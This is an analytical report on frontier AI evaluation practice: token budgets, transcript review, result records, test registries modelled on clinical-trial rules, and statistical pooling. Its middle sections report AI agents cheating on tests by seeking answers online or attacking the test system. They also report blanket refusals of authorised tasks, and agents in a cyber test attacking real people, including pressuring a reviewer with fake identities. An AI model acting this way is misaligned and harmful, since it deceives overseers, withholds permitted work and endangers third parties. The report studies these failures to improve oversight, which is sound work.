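The 11.7-point gain on FrontierMath is less certain than it looks, because the study used only 12 of the benchmark's problems and the gain equals about one and a half of them. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within the usual budget. But on AISI's hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens, so even that budget was too small to measure their best performance.

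AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a shorter account of this work, reports a gain of about 25% on software tasks. This differs from the table because it is measured from a budget of 1 million tokens, while the table starts from the largest budget in common use. Published budgets for TerminalBench range from under 1 million to 7.3 million tokens, so two published scores can differ because of the budget alone.

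Low token caps understate what a model can do most on long tasks. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a skilled person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week. With 2.5 million tokens, one recent model could reliably finish cyber tasks that take a person about 40 minutes, and raising the cap to 50 million extended this to about four hours. Newer models also benefit more from large budgets, so a fixed cap makes progress look slower than it is. AISI's cyber trend for the past year is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

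An older score from a small token budget is still valid as a minimum. Testers can compare it with new results if they record how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded in each new attempt. Suppose a model makes ten attempts, each capped at 50 million tokens. It succeeds after 1, 2, 8 and 30 million tokens and fails the other six times. Its score is 40% at the full budget, 30% at 10 million tokens and 20% at 2.5 million. Testers can compare the 20% with an older model's score at 2.5 million.

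*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) applies this method to two security benchmarks. Success rose with spending on one, but the most expensive runs did not necessarily do best on the other. The method assumes that the model would have worked in the same way under a lower cap. It can't estimate results for a higher cap, so a tester who stopped at 2.5 million tokens can't find out later what the model would have done with more.

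Many reports leave out the details that such comparisons need. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, criticises leading developers for publishing scores on the hacking benchmark Cybench without stating the token and turn limits. It also notes that OpenAI counts a task as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds in 20% of single attempts would score about 93% on that measure if the attempts were independent. Time limits can also make scores hard to compare. In *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), OpenAI's models did much better on Terminal-Bench with one agent program than with another, but most of the gap disappeared when the researchers allowed more time.

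Feedback also affects how much extra answers help. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that extra answers added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each one was right, and 9.3 points when it wasn't. Such feedback is realistic for a hacker, who can usually see whether an attack worked, but much less so for someone asking an open scientific question.

Testing costs less than one might expect. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that a run capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. But each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of points, so each further gain costs more. AISI is now trying to find the smallest budget beyond which a model stops solving new tasks.

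### Bugs, refusals and cheating

A small budget makes a model look weaker than it is. Software bugs and refusals usually do the same, whereas cheating can make it look stronger. Readers can't tell which of these happened from a pass rate, but they often can from a transcript, which is the full log of an attempt, including the model's messages, its actions and its tools' outputs.

AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts from its hacking challenges, in which nine models had each attempted 71 tasks ten times. Staff first read a sample of failed attempts, then used software to look for the same problems elsewhere. The most serious problem involved a model AISI called B4. In about 30% of its attempts, B4 did little except write variations on "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", usually in the tool for submitting answers. It used that tool 60,000 times across its 710 attempts.

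The scoring software marked all these runs as failures. An official who saw only the pass rate would have concluded that B4 lacked the skill, when it had not tried. AISI decided that it could not say whether B4 could solve those tasks.

Other models gave up only after working on a task for a while. They wrote that the task was impossible or asked the user for help, then stopped using their tools. AISI did not test how many of them would have succeeded with better prompts, so it is unclear how much these pass rates understate what the models could do.

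Bugs are harder to search for, because each one is different. AISI checked for some likely signs, such as a model "solving" a task in its first message, which would have suggested the scoring was broken. People reading the transcripts also found Singapore's scoring fault in the 2024 pilot. Even an accurate list of settings can mislead. AISI had set two models from one developer to a high level of reasoning, but the logs showed they hardly used any reasoning.

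Cheating has become a larger problem as models have become better at getting around tasks. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as reaching the goal by a shortcut that breaks the rules or falls outside the task. Some models looked for the answer online, and others attacked the testing system instead of the target. All five models tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a cheating rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

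AISI used a language model to find the cheating, checked the model's findings against examples that people had identified, and treats its counts as minimums. More capable models did not consistently cheat more. AISI thinks this means that a model's cheating depends heavily on how developers train it, not just on its ability. When asked, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half of the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating.

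These rates depend on what the testers count. Models often described a prohibited action as allowed, and AISI accepts that some may have misunderstood the rules. A researcher who has the transcripts, and not only the percentages, can recount with a stricter or looser definition.

AISI's staff read transcripts by hand before they publish capability results, and they know of no published result that cheating has inflated. Reading transcripts takes time that a tester may not have just before a launch. According to AISI, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

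Faults can also combine. In one of AISI's cyber tests, a setup mistake made the task impossible, and the model tried very persistently to cheat. Neither a failure nor a success on that task would have measured the model's hacking ability, because the model could only have succeeded by cheating.

### What a reusable record holds

A record that somebody else can use needs to contain at least the following:

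| What to record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The exact version of the model, how testers reached it and which safeguards were on | Nobody can repeat the test or tell whether safeguards caused the failures |
| The version of each task and any known faults | A corrected task looks like a better model |
| Prompts, tools, internet access and supporting software | A change of software looks like a change in ability |
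| Limits on tokens, turns, time and money | A model that ran out of budget looks incapable |
| The scoring rule, the number of attempts and any feedback | Success in one of 12 attempts looks like success in a single attempt |
| The result of each attempt and the tokens used by the time it succeeded | Nobody can work out the score at a smaller budget |
| The transcripts, or a count of the problems that reviewers found in them | Refusals, bugs and cheating stay hidden |

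Testing software already produces most of this, so the extra work is mainly labelling and storing it. The transcripts are the hardest part to share, because a transcript of a successful attempt at a hacking task contains the solution and perhaps a working attack. An institute could keep the transcripts private and still publish the other rows, along with how many attempts each kind of fault affected.

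### A common format for results

Even good records are hard to combine if every tester arranges them differently. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) proposes a common format and a public repository. It gives the example of LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model. Two teams used different software to run it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and published scores of 63.7 and 48.8. A reader who saw only the scores could easily think they came from two models of very different ability.

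A record in the format has five blocks. One gives the source, including who ran the test, whether they were independent of the developer, and whether the result came from a new run or from an existing paper or leaderboard. Another identifies the model and how the testers accessed it, because the same weights can give different answers when different companies host them. The configuration block holds settings such as temperature and the number of samples. Unknown settings are marked as missing instead of being filled in with the usual value.

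The results block gives the direction and range of the scale so that readers can interpret the score. For example, 0.31 is good on a test of toxic language, where lower is better, but poor on a coding test. The block also includes any estimate of uncertainty. The optional last block holds item-level data, including prompts, answers and scores. For agents, it can also include every use of a tool.

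The repository keeps both LLaMA scores. Contributors who want to change a record have to correct or retract it openly. By May 2026, Batzner and colleagues had collected more than 200,000 results on 2,273 benchmarks, from sources that used 31 formats.

They could collect so many partly because the format has few required fields. That suits old results whose settings nobody wrote down, but it also means a record can be valid without listing the token budget. Government institutes should hold themselves to a stricter standard, since they run their own tests and know the settings.

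### The case for item-level data

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should normally publish item-level data whenever law and ethics allow. Average scores hide faults in individual questions. For example, if strong models fail a question that weak models pass, the answer key may be wrong, but an average score doesn't show which questions each model failed.

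The paper introduces OpenEval to show that such sharing is practical. The repository contains more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 test items. The paper also gives an example of something average scores don't explain. Recent models score higher on MMLU-Pro than older models did on MMLU, although MMLU-Pro is meant to be harder. The models may have improved, or the questions may have leaked into their training data. Researchers would have to examine individual items to find out.

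The risk of leaks is also the main objection to publishing. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* considers this risk manageable and less harmful than making decisions based on poorly checked claims. It adds that item-level data help researchers find leaked questions by letting them look for items on which models do suspiciously well.

These replies are convincing for benchmarks that are already public, but less so for a government's secret test of weapons knowledge. Even there, an institute could replace each question with a code number and publish only the results. Researchers could then estimate how hard each question is, calculate the uncertainty properly and spot questions with unusual results. The institute would still need to let a few trusted outsiders read the questions to check their wording.

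### Inspect and other shared tools

UK AISI built software for its own tests and has given much of it away. Inspect, which it released in May 2024, runs tests, scores the results and keeps detailed logs. Inspect Evals adds more than 200 ready-made tests, and Inspect Scout helps testers analyse transcripts. It has since released Transect, which helps people follow what an agent did, and optstop, which repeats a test until the estimate is precise enough. A tester who uses optstop should record the number of attempts at each task, because that number will vary.

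In June 2026 AISI published its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the rest of the equipment that a testing team needs. It has five layers:

- Evaluate covers the testing framework itself.
- Isolate covers running tests safely.
- Connect manages access to developers' models, including costs and audit records.
- Run provides researchers with machines, data and computing power.
- Scale covers hosting the largest open-weight models.

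New testing teams usually have to work out much of this themselves. UK AISI presented the playbook to other members of the International Network in Seoul that July.

The evidence that others use these tools is good, though much of it comes from AISI. METR has built its testing platform on Inspect. Apollo Research, another evaluator, tried Inspect for three months and then abandoned its own framework. AISI also reports that other government institutions use it, without naming them, and that more than 240 people have contributed to the code. Batzner and colleagues, who are outside AISI, count Inspect among three widely used testing frameworks and wrote a program that converts its logs to their own format.

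Inspect is probably the most durable product of commissioned testing so far. It works on new models, and its code is open, so others could maintain it if AISI lost funding or changed priorities. But because METR, Apollo and several governments share the tool, a bug could affect all their results in the same way, and the matching results would then look like confirmation.

Anyone can download Inspect, but sharing the tool doesn't share AISI's unpublished results or show what any model can do. The token budget study does share a finding, because it names the models and budgets and reports what happened. AISI could publish many more findings with little work by converting its old Inspect logs and removing the sensitive text, though it might need developers' permission to name their models.

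### The incident that paused AISI's riskiest tests

In late July 2026, AISI was running seven models on both an old cyber range and a new one, which would help put results from the two on the same scale. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, reports that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the person reviewing it. The reviewer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

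AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure the most the models could do. Mistakes in some of its instructions also made it appear that there was no legitimate solution, but some agents with correct instructions misbehaved too. Nobody was watching the runs live, but general security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, and staff stopped the tests within about an hour.

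AISI published enough detail for readers to do some analysis themselves. It named the models, which it had not done in its Trends Report, and gave run counts for the two that misbehaved: Anthropic's Mythos 5 in 9 of 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. These figures are a poor guide to how often either model would misbehave elsewhere, because the faulty instructions affected some runs and the runs were not independent. Later agents found and used material that an earlier one had left online.

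AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and planned an outside review by METR. OpenAI published its own account, which also covers a separate incident at the testing company Irregular. Anthropic also did its own analysis, according to AISI (2026).

In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) published the most useful follow-up for general knowledge, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They recreated the test in a simulation, where they could vary the conditions without endangering anyone. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. UK AISI had reported in September that a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, attempted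 such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

By 1 October AISI could resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and changed how it designs them. The new limits on internet access may lower scores on the cyber ranges, so AISI will need to retest at least one older model under them before it can compare new results with those from before July.

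## Registering tests and reporting every result

Testers can keep excellent records of a test without anyone outside the institute hearing about it. If the unpublished results differ from the published ones, a reader who combines the published results will get a wrong answer, even if the testers ran every test carefully.

In 1979, Robert Rosenthal used the term "file drawer problem" for the tendency of studies that find no effect to go unpublished. *Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) describes Rosenthal's worst case, in which journals publish only the 5% of studies that find an effect by luck. Suppose 20 teams test a useless drug, and each has a 1 in 20 chance of a false positive. On average, one team will seem to find a benefit. If the other 19 don't publish their results, doctors will read only about the trial that seemed to succeed.

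### Antidepressants in the journals and in the regulator's files

Unpublished results are hard to study, but *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) could include them because the FDA, which approves drugs in the United States, had them on file. A company has to tell the FDA in advance about every trial it intends to use in an application, including how it will analyse the data. It later hands over the raw data, and FDA statisticians check the analysis. The researchers took the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and looked for each trial in the journals.

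| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published in line with the FDA's view | Published as positive anyway | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Journal articles covered 51 trials and presented 48 of them (94%) as favourable. In the FDA's files, 51% of trials were favourable. Journals had not published 23 of the trials in those files (31%).

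The researchers also measured the drugs' apparent effect as the difference between the drug and placebo groups divided by the standard deviation of patients' scores. Across all 74 trials the effect was 0.31. For the published trials alone, it was 0.37 using the FDA's figures and 0.41 using the journals' own figures. So a little over half of the exaggeration came from leaving trials out, and the rest came from how authors wrote up the published ones. In 11 articles, the planned main result was not significant and the authors presented a different, favourable result as the main one. Nine of those articles omitted the planned result altogether.

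The drugs still did better than placebo on average, but their benefit looked about a third larger in journals than it was. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether authors had failed to submit the missing trials or editors had rejected them.

The study also shows that a regulator's archive can be valuable. The FDA had not corrected the journals, but it had kept the plans and results of failed trials alongside the successful ones, so outsiders could correct the published record years later. For the eight older drugs, the researchers relied on paper copies that colleagues had obtained through freedom of information requests.

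AISI and CAISI presumably have archives like this for AI models. A similar comparison of their published and unpublished tests would show in which direction the public record is biased.

### Registration and the duty to report

Registering a trial's main outcome in advance makes it harder to switch to a more favorable one later, and a duty to report addresses trials whose results would otherwise go unreported. American law now requires both for many trials. *FDAAA Title VIII-Public Law 110-85* (2007) greatly expanded ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry created under an earlier law. The National Library of Medicine (2008), which runs the registry, had 90 days to expand it, a year to open a results database, and up to two years to add data on side effects.

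Sponsors must report results within a year of the last patient's last measurement for the main outcome. The law mainly covers drug and device trials after the earliest phase, and sponsors can apply to delay some results for up to two more years, according to the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker*. If a sponsor fails to register a trial's outcomes beforehand, the registry must attach a notice of this to the trial's entry, according to the US Code as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile.

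The best-known evidence that registration changes results comes from heart research. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute had funded since 1970. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published from 2000 on.

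Kaplan and Irvin favour the explanation that researchers could no longer pick their best result after seeing the data, and they found some direct support for it. Of the 25 later trials, 12 had a significant favourable result on a heart-related measure other than the declared main outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, they might have presented those 12 trials as successes.

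Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that their design can't prove that registration caused the drop. None of the earlier trials had registered before publication and all of the later ones had, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the difference. They ruled out a few explanations, such as later drugs being compared more often with other treatments, because the share of trials using a placebo hardly changed. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new drug to help, and the institute had become much more involved in running its trials.

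Another reason for caution is that 18 of the 25 later trials in Kaplan and Irvin's list received their first funding before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened. Many of them probably registered before publication but well after they began, which is a weaker safeguard than registering at the start.

A follow-up on antidepressants, *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022), supports the same conclusion. It repeated the comparison for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. Authors had reported 47% of the negative trials faithfully, up from 11% for the older drugs, counted the same way. Journals exaggerated the effect by 0.05, down from 0.10, but that is still a fifth of the effect in the FDA's files.

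The paper's list of trials allows a rough check on whether registration improved reporting. Authors faithfully reported six of the eight negative trials that have a registry number, and one of the seven that don't. However, five of the seven unnumbered trials tested the same drug, vilazodone, so the pattern may reflect that drug's history more than registration.

### How many sponsors comply

Many sponsors ignored the American deadline, and the FDA rarely acted. In September 2019, the Oxford researchers behind the compliance tracker checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results for 41% of them on time and 64% in total, and compliance had not improved since July 2018. Companies did better than universities and other non-commercial sponsors. A study like this has no comparison group that the law didn't cover, so it can't show how many sponsors would have reported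 without the law.

The FDA (2026) reports that 29.6% of trials very likely to be covered by reporting rules have no reported results, compared with 36% in 2019. The law firm King & Spalding points out that the agency did not say what period it had examined, so part of the improvement may come from counting different trials.

A sponsor can in theory be fined up to $11,569 a day, the maximum the tracker uses, which comes to more than $4 million for a year's delay. But the FDA had sent 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices, and had fined nobody, according to McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*. Enforcement has increased a little. In March 2026 the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, and in October it sent noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters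 to 2 biotechs over lack of trial*).

Europe's newer system has the same problem. Since 2022, EU law has required sponsors to report drug trials on a central registry within 12 months. Bruckner's *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* covers the first 234 trials to fall due. Sponsors reported 116 on time and 20 late, and gave no substantive results for 98. His team also found 47 supposed results documents that left out a main outcome, the number of participants, or both. Regulators had apparently never checked the contents. Officials promised better reminders and monitoring in the European Medicines Agency's *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026), along with public counts of reported trials by the end of 2026. They left any tougher measures to national governments.

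A legal duty still seems to work better than a recommendation. The BMJ Group's *Better adherence is required for greater research transparency, say researchers* (2026) covers European studies of medicines already on sale, and reports particularly poor compliance among studies whose sponsors were only advised to post their plans and results. This evidence is also observational, and sponsors with a legal duty may differ in other ways.

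The closest medical parallel to a commissioned evaluation is a trial that a regulator asks for. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports on 88 American trials that companies had to run, or had agreed to run, as part of a drug's approval. Companies completed 76 by the end of 2023 and published 67 of them, or 88%, a much better record than for trials in general. But they published only 75% of the completed safety trials, compared with 94% of the efficacy trials, and a register of AI tests would mostly contain safety tests.

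Despite these failings, the registry has made missing results visible. In 2008 Turner and colleagues had to use FDA reviews to work out which trials were missing. In 2026 the FDA could write to thousands of sponsors about particular overdue trials, and anyone can look up the same trials online.

### Food companies have to announce their studies

The European Union took a different approach to food and pesticides. Its regulators rely heavily on studies that applicants pay for, a practice that became notorious because of the weedkiller glyphosate. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed glyphosate as probably carcinogenic, while the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) found it unlikely to cause cancer, partly based on unpublished company studies. More than a million Europeans signed a petition that asked, among other things, for regulators to rely only on published studies.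 Meanwhile, American lawsuits had made public internal documents from the manufacturer, Monsanto.

EFSA refused to release parts of the company studies, and four members of the European Parliament sued. They won in March 2019, in *Hautala and Others v EFSA*. The EU's General Court held that the public interest in information about emissions into the environment overrides a company's commercial interest in secrecy.

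Three months later the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2019/1381* (2019), which requires companies to notify EFSA of the studies they commission to support an application. The laboratory must notify EFSA too, so a company would need the laboratory's help to hide a bad study. EFSA keeps the notifications in a database, according to a summary by the European Parliament. EFSA can treat an application as invalid if the company, without good reason, leaves out a study it had announced or relies on one it hadn't. The resulting delay in reaching the market penalizes the company without a fine.

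EFSA publishes the supporting studies themselves later, once it has accepted an application as valid, according to *New legislation on transparency and sustainability of the EU risk assessment model*, a set of official questions and answers. It does this automatically, in a form that people can search and download. Companies can ask it to keep parts confidential but have to justify the request. The law firm Keller and Heckman reports a complaint from the US Department of Agriculture that publication at this stage exposes American companies' confidential business information.

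### What an entry for a model evaluation would contain

A register of model evaluations could combine features of all of these. The testing institute would file an entry before the first scored attempt and complete it by a fixed date. Each entry would have a serial number, so that readers could see when a test's results were missing.

The table sets out such an entry and fills it in for the AI Security Institute's (AISI) April 2026 test of the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The right-hand column draws on AISI's unusually informative account, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, and marks in bold what that account leaves out.

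| Field | What the tester files | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Before the test: what officials want to know, and which result would change their decision | To assess the model's cyber capabilities. **Decision and threshold: not given** |
| Model | Before the test: exact version, safeguards and type of access | The model announced on 7 April. **Snapshot, safeguards and access terms: not given** |
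| Planned protocol | Before the test: tasks, tools, token budget, number of attempts, scoring and comparison models | Used in the test: five attempts at each hacking challenge, with up to 50 million tokens on the harder ones; ten attempts at The Last Ones, a cyber range, with up to 100 million tokens. **Plan made in advance: not given** |
| Stopping rule | Before the test: when an attempt ends, and when the testers stop making attempts | Token caps as above. **Rule for the number of attempts: not given** |
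| Result | After the test: every planned outcome, including failures, with the number of attempts | 73% on expert-level challenges; full attack on The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts; a second range, Cooling Tower, not completed. **Number of attempts at Cooling Tower: not given** |
| Deviations | After the test: what changed from the plan, when and why | **Not given** |
| Withheld | After the test: what is missing, the reason, and the date of release | **Results of single attempts, reasons for withholding them and release date: not given** |

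AISI reported its results well. It named the model, gave scores for comparison models and warned that its ranges have no defenders. It also explained the model's failure on Cooling Tower, which imitates the computer systems that control industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office network that comes before those systems, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with them.

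Most of the gaps concern what AISI planned to do. Publishing a plan after a model's launch would reveal almost nothing to criminals or rivals, and it would help readers judge the results. For example, AISI ran Mythos Preview ten times on The Last Ones, all with the large token budget. It ran three older models 15 times each with a tenth of that budget and five times each with the full budget. Cost may well explain the difference, but readers can't tell whether AISI chose these numbers before or after seeing some results.

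A stopping rule matters because each extra attempt makes a result such as "the model completed the attack" more likely. A tester can make the same model seem alarming by continuing until it succeeds, or safe by stopping early once it looks harmless. If the tester registered the rule before testing, readers can exclude both possibilities.

Governments could start such a register without new legislation, because the institutes run the tests and ministers can tell them to file entries. Agreements with developers may need changing, though. A simple check based on Europe's food rule could catch omissions. Developers could file a one-line notice each time they hand over a model for testing, and the registrar could match these notices with the institute's entries. Officials could also refuse to rely on any test the institute hadn't registered, except in an emergency.

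Bruckner's empty documents show that format matters. Each entry should have numeric fields that a computer can check, and the registrar should reject results that don't include the number of attempts.

### Unreleased models

A developer's most obvious objection is that a registry entry would reveal a model before its launch. Sealing the entry mostly solves this. The institute files the full plan with the registrar, and the public sees only a serial number, a date and perhaps the field of the test, such as biology. The registrar publishes the rest when the developer releases the model.

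The United States already does something similar for medical device trials. If regulators have not yet cleared a device for any use, ClinicalTrials.gov normally withholds the trial's registration details until they clear it, though the company testing the device can allow earlier posting (FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 42. Public Health § 42.11.35*).

Readers would need assurance that nobody had edited the plan while it was sealed. The registrar could publish a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the document. Changing a single word of the plan would produce a different string, so anyone could check the opened plan against the published hash.

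Even a sealed entry that shows only a serial number and a date can hint at when a company plans to launch a model. Only a handful of companies submit models for testing, so rivals who see a new entry in March might expect a launch in April. Publishing sealed entries in quarterly batches would make the timing harder to guess. Each entry also needs a deadline for unsealing, perhaps a year after filing. Otherwise the entry for an abandoned model would stay sealed forever, and a company may abandon a model because the tests went badly.

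### Tests that change as they go

Testers object that they can't plan everything in advance, because good testing involves following up on surprises. A red-teamer who finds a weak spot in a model's safeguards should investigate it, even if that means departing from the plan.

Registration doesn't forbid reporting unplanned findings. The heart researchers Kaplan and Irvin studied could still report the 12 favourable results on other measures, but readers could see that the researchers hadn't set out to find them. An AI tester could likewise report an unplanned finding, label it as unplanned, and register a proper test of it for the next model.

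Testers can often register the rule they will use to adapt their tests. AISI's tiered testing already follows such a rule, with worrying automated results leading to manual work and then to red-teaming. An institute would only need to specify beforehand how large an increase in automated scores triggers the next tier. For red-teaming, it could register the goal, the number of expert hours and what counts as success, and leave the methods open.

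The objection is still partly right, because an entry for open-ended red-teaming would constrain the testers much less than one for an automated test and would give readers less protection against selective reporting. But it would at least record how much effort the testers made. If experts fail to break a model's safeguards, the result means little unless readers know whether the experts spent two days or two months trying.

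A register could also lead testers to stick to a bad plan or write a vague one, if journalists treat every deviation as misconduct. AISI's cyber tests in July 2026 had faulty instructions, and a tester who notices such a fault halfway through should fix it and record the change. The registrar could reduce the stigma by requiring testers to fill in the deviations field of every entry, even if only with "none".

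### Failures that help attackers

The last objection is that publishing failures could help attackers. Reporting that a model couldn't complete an attack gives them little help beyond steering them to a different model, but a detailed entry about a safeguard failure could amount to instructions.

Delaying publication makes sense when a test finds a weakness that the developer can repair, as long as the entry sets a deadline for publishing the result. Without a deadline, a company could keep the result secret by never finishing the repair. The delay also has to be much shorter than the two extra years that American drug sponsors can get, because after two years the model will probably be obsolete and its results of little use to anyone choosing or regulating current models.

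Some details will stay dangerous for years, such as the questions in a test of weapons knowledge or a jailbreak that works on open-weight models. A summary-only entry suits these cases because it would list the field, the number of attempts and the number of successes, but permanently omit the tasks and methods.

Summary-only entries are the easiest to abuse, because outsiders cannot check them and an institute short of time will be tempted to file everything that way. Turner and colleagues could correct the journals only because the FDA had the full plans and results. The registrar should therefore receive the complete entry even when the public gets only a summary. Each year, someone with clearance who does not work for the testing institute should check a sample of the summaries against the complete entries.

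## Pooling results into general findings

Once enough results are on record, people can combine them into claims about AI models in general, such as how fast they are getting better at hacking. Most such public claims come from AISI, which published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025 and updated several findings in 2026. Its cyber findings are the easiest to assess because AISI has named more of the models involved and other testers have measured similar things.

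### From success rates to a time horizon

Success rates don't work well for tracking progress over several years, because models eventually solve nearly everything in a test. A time horizon instead measures a model's ability by how long a human expert would need for the longest tasks the model can complete with a given reliability. The AI Security Institute adopted this method from the non-profit METR for its Trends Report.

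Testers give each task a length, the time a human expert needs to complete it. They run the model on each task several times and record how often it succeeds. They then fit a curve that shows how the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and find the length at which the curve reaches 50% or 80%.

Suppose a model solves half of the tasks that take an expert an hour, and its log-odds of success fall by 0.7 each time the tasks double in length. An 80% success rate is about 1.4 higher in log-odds than a 50% rate, so the task length has to be halved twice, to 15 minutes. The model's time horizon is therefore an hour at 50% reliability and 15 minutes at 80%, and a report that gives only one of these figures needs to include the reliability level.

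AISI's May 2026 post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, capped at 2.5 million tokens per attempt, had a time horizon of 16 minutes at 80% reliability, measured in a human expert's working time. The figure applies only to tasks like AISI's, which are self-contained puzzles such as working out what a program does without seeing its source code. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of these tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

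To measure how fast the horizon is growing, testers take the best model at each date and plot the base-2 logarithm of its horizon against its release date. A straight line that rises one unit every eight months means the horizon doubles every eight months.

### From eight months to under five

The AI Security Institute's Trends Report found that the length of cyber tasks models could complete half of the time had grown from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. It put the doubling time at roughly eight months but called this an "estimated upper bound", so the Institute already thought that progress might be faster.

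By February 2026, AISI had a new internal estimate, which it published in May, that the length of tasks models can complete with 80% reliability doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, models can complete tasks nearly six times as long after a year, compared with 2.8 times as long if the length doubles every eight months.

Part of the change may come from the choice of period. The chart in the Trends Report starts in early 2023, while the 4.7-month estimate starts in late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. If progress sped up then, a line through the whole period would average slower early progress with faster later progress, and each estimate could be right for its own period. A reader would need the horizon of every model used in each estimate to separate this effect from any further acceleration.

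METR's results support the faster figure. AISI calculated from them that the horizon for software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. METR's tasks are different and cover a broader set of skills, so the agreement adds some evidence. But that evidence is not fully independent, because the two organisations use the same method and test many of the same models.

Then two models nearly exceeded what the tasks could measure. AISI has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the small token cap. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the cap. A curve can show where a model starts to fail only if the model fails at some task length, so the upper limits of both estimates are very uncertain. Without the cap, AISI could not calculate a horizon for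 the latest models. It keeps the cap to make results comparable over time.

The weakest evidence for the time horizon is therefore this handful of long tasks, few of which have human timings. Outsiders can't rerun the tasks because AISI keeps them private, but they could check the curve and the trend if AISI published each task's human time and each model's success rate on it.

### What a hierarchical model shares

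Test results are nested because each attempt belongs to a task, each task belongs to a type, and one model made all the attempts. An analyst who ignores this will be too confident in the results. A model that solves a task once will probably solve it again, so ten attempts at each of ten tasks provide less evidence than 100 independent attempts. If the correlation between attempts at the same task is 0.5, the 100 attempts contain about as much information as 18 independent ones (100 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5)).

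Luettgau and four colleagues at AISI built a hierarchical Bayesian framework for analysing such data, described in *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). A Bayesian analysis gives a range of possible values with a probability for each, while simpler methods give a single best estimate. AISI's introduction for general readers, also titled *HiBayES*, presents the framework as a response to the move from question sets to complex tests of agents.

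A hierarchical model is a compromise between treating every task as unrelated and treating all tasks as the same. It assumes that the success rates on tasks of one type are scattered around a common average, and it uses all the results to estimate both the average and the scatter. Each task's estimate then moves towards the average, by a lot if the testers made few attempts and by a little if they made many:

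weight on the task's own result = scatter between tasks ÷ (scatter between tasks + chance variation in the task's result)

Both quantities on the right are variances. Suppose a model succeeds in five out of five attempts at a web hacking task. Its average success rate on similar tasks is 60%, and the true rates across those tasks have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a variance of 0.04. The variance from chance over five attempts is about 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 5, or 0.048. The task's own result therefore gets a weight of 45%, and the estimated success rate is 78% instead of 100%. If the model had succeeded in 50 out of 50 attempts, the weight would be 89% and the estimate would be 96%.

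Analysts can pool results across models in the same way. If earlier models did poorly on a task, the analyst can start by assuming that a new model will too, and so needs fewer runs. This is useful when each run is expensive or the developer provides access for only a few days. But pooling can mislead if the tasks or models are less alike than the analyst assumes. For example, if a model always solves one task because the answer leaked into its training data, pulling its score on that task towards the average makes the leak harder to notice.

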